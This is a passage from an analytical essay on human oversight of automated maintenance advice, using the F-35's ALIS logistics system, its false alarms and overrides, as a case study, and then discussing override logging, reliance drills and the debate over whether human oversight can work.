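Following wrong advice also kept aircraft on the ground. One base told GAO that its aircraft spent 9,262 hours on the ground in a year, 9% of possible flight hours, waiting for answers to ALIS problems, mainly with parts records. Another reported 2,200 hours in six months. Staff had to send each problem to the contractor, sometimes waited months for an answer, and couldn't search for solutions that other squadrons had already received. Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* reports that the Pentagon's chief weapons tester wrote that the military was grounding aircraft the system wrongly listed as unfit.

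The decision to fly anyway depended on the base, the type of part and the circumstances. One commander generally required staff to fix the data before a flight but said that in wartime his squadron would fly without doing so and accept the risk. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which covers predictive maintenance in the military, similarly notes that learned systems tend to be unable to account for some strategic facts that affect a maintenance schedule. An override can therefore be justified even when the advice is technically correct. This complicates the wrongful rejection rate, because a commander who knowingly accepts a worn part for an urgent mission hasn't made the same mistake as a technician who didn't believe the warning.

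#### False alarms from the aircraft itself

ALIS also passed on faults reported by the aircraft's own diagnostic software, many of which were false. According to a report by the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), quoted by Gizmodo, a large number of false alarms still led to work orders that nobody could usefully carry out. The programme used software filters to screen out false alarms, but new aircraft software and hardware tended to produce new ones, and the filters lagged behind the updates. The same drift would affect a learned filter trained on the previous version. Maintainers came to distrust ALIS and developed their own workarounds.

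It is uncertain how often ALIS was wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said* reports that a congressman, after visiting maintainers at a Florida base, said the system had an 80% false-positive rate. If he meant that 80% of the alerts were false, one in five was real, which is about the level EASA accepts for helicopter vibration monitors and far better than in the bearing example. The number of alerts also matters, because a squadron can tolerate four false alerts for every real one if it gets five alerts a month, but not if it gets hundreds a week.

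#### What the replacement has changed

The Pentagon is replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), a cloud-based system with faster computers and software that is easier to update. DOT&E (2024) reported that squadrons were receiving the new hardware but were still running the ALIS software on it. Faster computers make screens load sooner, which addresses a complaint about ALIS, but they don't supply a part's missing record.

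The move from ALIS to its replacement, ODIN, was still incomplete in the 2025 fiscal year. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers that year, recommends that the programme correct security weaknesses in the ALIS software before moving it to ODIN.

By April 2026 the Pentagon had given GAO documents showing that it now measures ODIN's performance and its effect on the fleet. GAO had first recommended performance measures in 2014. The measures include how quickly staff can complete certain maintenance tasks, and they are linked to the share of aircraft able to fly missions. These are sensible for a logistics system, but a squadron can raise that share either by fixing bad records or by overriding more warnings. Counting wrongful groundings, and overrides that later proved mistaken, would distinguish the two.

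### Logs and drills

The F-35 accounts show that people often overrode ALIS and why, but don't give either of the two rates. GAO collected its examples through visits, interviews and a questionnaire. To calculate the rates, a squadron would need to log every grounding signal, the decision, the reason for it, and what an inspection later found. An operator of a learned model needs the same four entries. Both need the reason to distinguish a deliberate risk from a misjudgement, and the inspection finding to tell whether the override was right.

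Human corrections easily go unrecorded. When an F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. DOT&E reports that ALIS can't log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended to under-report them afterwards, so the official reliability figures make the systems look more stable than they are. In several annual reports, DOT&E has recommended recording the resets automatically. Corrections can also go unrecorded in a workshop, when an experienced technician ignores a model's bad advice without reporting it. The supplier then never learns that the advice was bad, and the technician's replacement may follow it.

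The AI Act would only partly fix this. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system after sale. A provider could reasonably include overrides among these events, but the article doesn't mention them. The error reports that the FAA requires from some airlines cover the monitor's mistakes, not staff decisions. Operators also have a reason to keep an override log private, since it would show outsiders where the product failed and where an employee was wrong.

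Hunter and colleagues propose a method that is quicker than waiting for real errors. Their "reliance drill" tests whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. They use healthcare as their worked example and do not test the method. In helicopter maintenance, a supervisor might replay recordings from a known gearbox failure with a falsely reassuring score and see whether the engineer objects. The drill has to use recorded data or a helicopter that can't leave the hangar, so that a wrong answer harms nobody.

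A modest number of drills would be informative. If a team recognises all 14 of 14 planted errors, it can claim with 95% confidence that its correction rate is at least 80%. At one drill per engineer each month, a single engineer would need 14 months to complete that many, whereas a team of seven would need two, though the pooled result would hide differences between its members. Engineers who expect drills may also become suspicious of all advice, so the supervisor should mix in correct advice and count how often they reject it. Drills test only how engineers respond to the advice they are shown, so they can't measure the ability to find a fault in a part that nobody asks them to examine.

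### Better design, or someone to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether human oversight of this kind can work. Senoner and colleagues regard explanations as a powerful decision aid, and Article 14 rests on a similar belief that people can correct a system if they have suitable tools and information. On the other side, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't perform the oversight policies assign to them, and that such policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems.

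The factory experiment supports the case for design, because changing the display while keeping the same model and task cut the number of wrong decisions from about 13 to about 3. The G-WNSR accident also supports it, since a program that simply listed the exceedances would probably have prevented the two engineers' mistake.

But the same experiment also supports the critics. A company that gave its workers only a score could truthfully say that a person made every decision, but it would have had more errors than if it had used the model alone, each recorded under an employee's name. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Many of the tasks were unlike maintenance, and the combination tended to do well where people alone outperformed the AI. This is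 a reason to expect more from a technician who can open the gearbox than from an analyst who sees only the score.

The F-35 only partly fits either view. Its squadrons had the authority to correct wrong advice and did so, usually with good evidence. This kept aircraft flying that bad data would have grounded, but it also moved risk onto squadron leaders. When a record was missing, they had to decide whether to accept the danger, even though the contractor had built ALIS and managed the supply chain that delivered the parts. Because the squadrons coped, there was less pressure to repair the records. If staff override the same kind of alert every week, the operator should treat the pattern as a fault in the system, even if every override is correct.

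Interface design helps least with missed faults, because even a clear screen gives technicians no reason to open a bearing that the model has not flagged. If that bearing fails, an investigator could still find that a technician had the power to inspect it and didn't, which is the position Elish describes. Green proposes that an organisation should have to show that oversight works before relying on it. For a maintenance model, the operator would have to report how often its staff correct false alarms and how often they correct missed faults. The rate for missed faults would be zero unless someone was still inspecting parts that the model had not flagged.
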